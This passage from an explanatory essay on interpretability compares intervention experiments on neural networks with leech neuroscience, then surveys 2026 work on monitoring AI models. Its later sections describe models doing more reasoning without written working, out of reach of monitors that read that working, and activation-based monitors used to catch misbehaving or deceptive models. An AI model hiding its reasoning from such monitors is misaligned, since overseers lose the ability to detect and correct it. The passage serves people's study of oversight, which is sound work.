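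The "rabbit" experiment passes part of the test, because suppressing a naturally active feature led to the other word that was naturally active. Adding "green" to a poem where it did not fit is much more like stimulating cell 204 during a meal. Jenner and colleagues used activations from real chess positions, so their patches were not arbitrary either, but they mainly measured how much less likely the best move became. Knowing which move replaced it would reveal more about how the network chooses.

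None of these experiments fully shows where the network compares the competing options. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and a later step favoured "rabbit". Patching the evidence for each word separately, as in the test for a relay, could help to find that step.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

One reason artificial networks are easier to study than leeches is that researchers can inspect every weight and activation, provided the model's owner gives them access. Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the work on Claude, which is partly why Maar and colleagues used open models.

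The second advantage of a network is that researchers can repeat the same run with the same random draws and change only one activation. Any difference in the result must come from that change. In the leech experiments, no one could return a nerve cord to its exact state before a shock and repeat the shock without the current in cell 208.

Within one pass through a language model, layer 12 cannot affect layer 11, so a signal in layer 11 cannot be a copy sent back from layer 12. It can still be a copy of something earlier, including something from a previous token. In a brain, feedback from later stages to earlier ones is much harder to rule out. The Sokoban network is more like a brain in this respect, because its layers update repeatedly and it has feedback.

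Researchers can find the same cell in different leeches, an advantage that artificial networks lack. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A layer of 1,000 units can therefore be put in any order, so unit 208 in one network has no particular relation to unit 208 in a separately trained one. Different versions of one model are an exception because they start from the same weights.

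The game-playing networks partly avoid this problem. The chess and Sokoban networks keep separate activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look for information about h4, much as leech researchers know where to look for cell 208. A language model has a position for each token, but no fixed place for a rhyme, let alone for a decision to deceive someone. Researchers can also learn a lot about one model from thousands of runs, as they can about one leech from thousands of trials, but those runs don't show how much another model might differ.

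### The state of the search in December 2026

Researchers are now putting less effort into complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could try to solve directly.

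One reason to search for decisions inside a network is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let an observer catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

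The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Lindsey reports a similar trend in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Models can therefore do more of the computation behind an answer where only someone with access to the activations could see it.

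Tools for reading those activations are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a method in *Circuits Updates* that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. In their tests, it identified the unwritten steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

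If a relay carries the result of a choice before the model acts, a monitor can raise an alarm by reading the relay, without finding where the choice was made. But Lindsey's team also investigates why models have behaved badly, including what in the situation drove their decisions. To do that, investigators have to trace the signal back from the relay to the point where a different input could still have changed the outcome.
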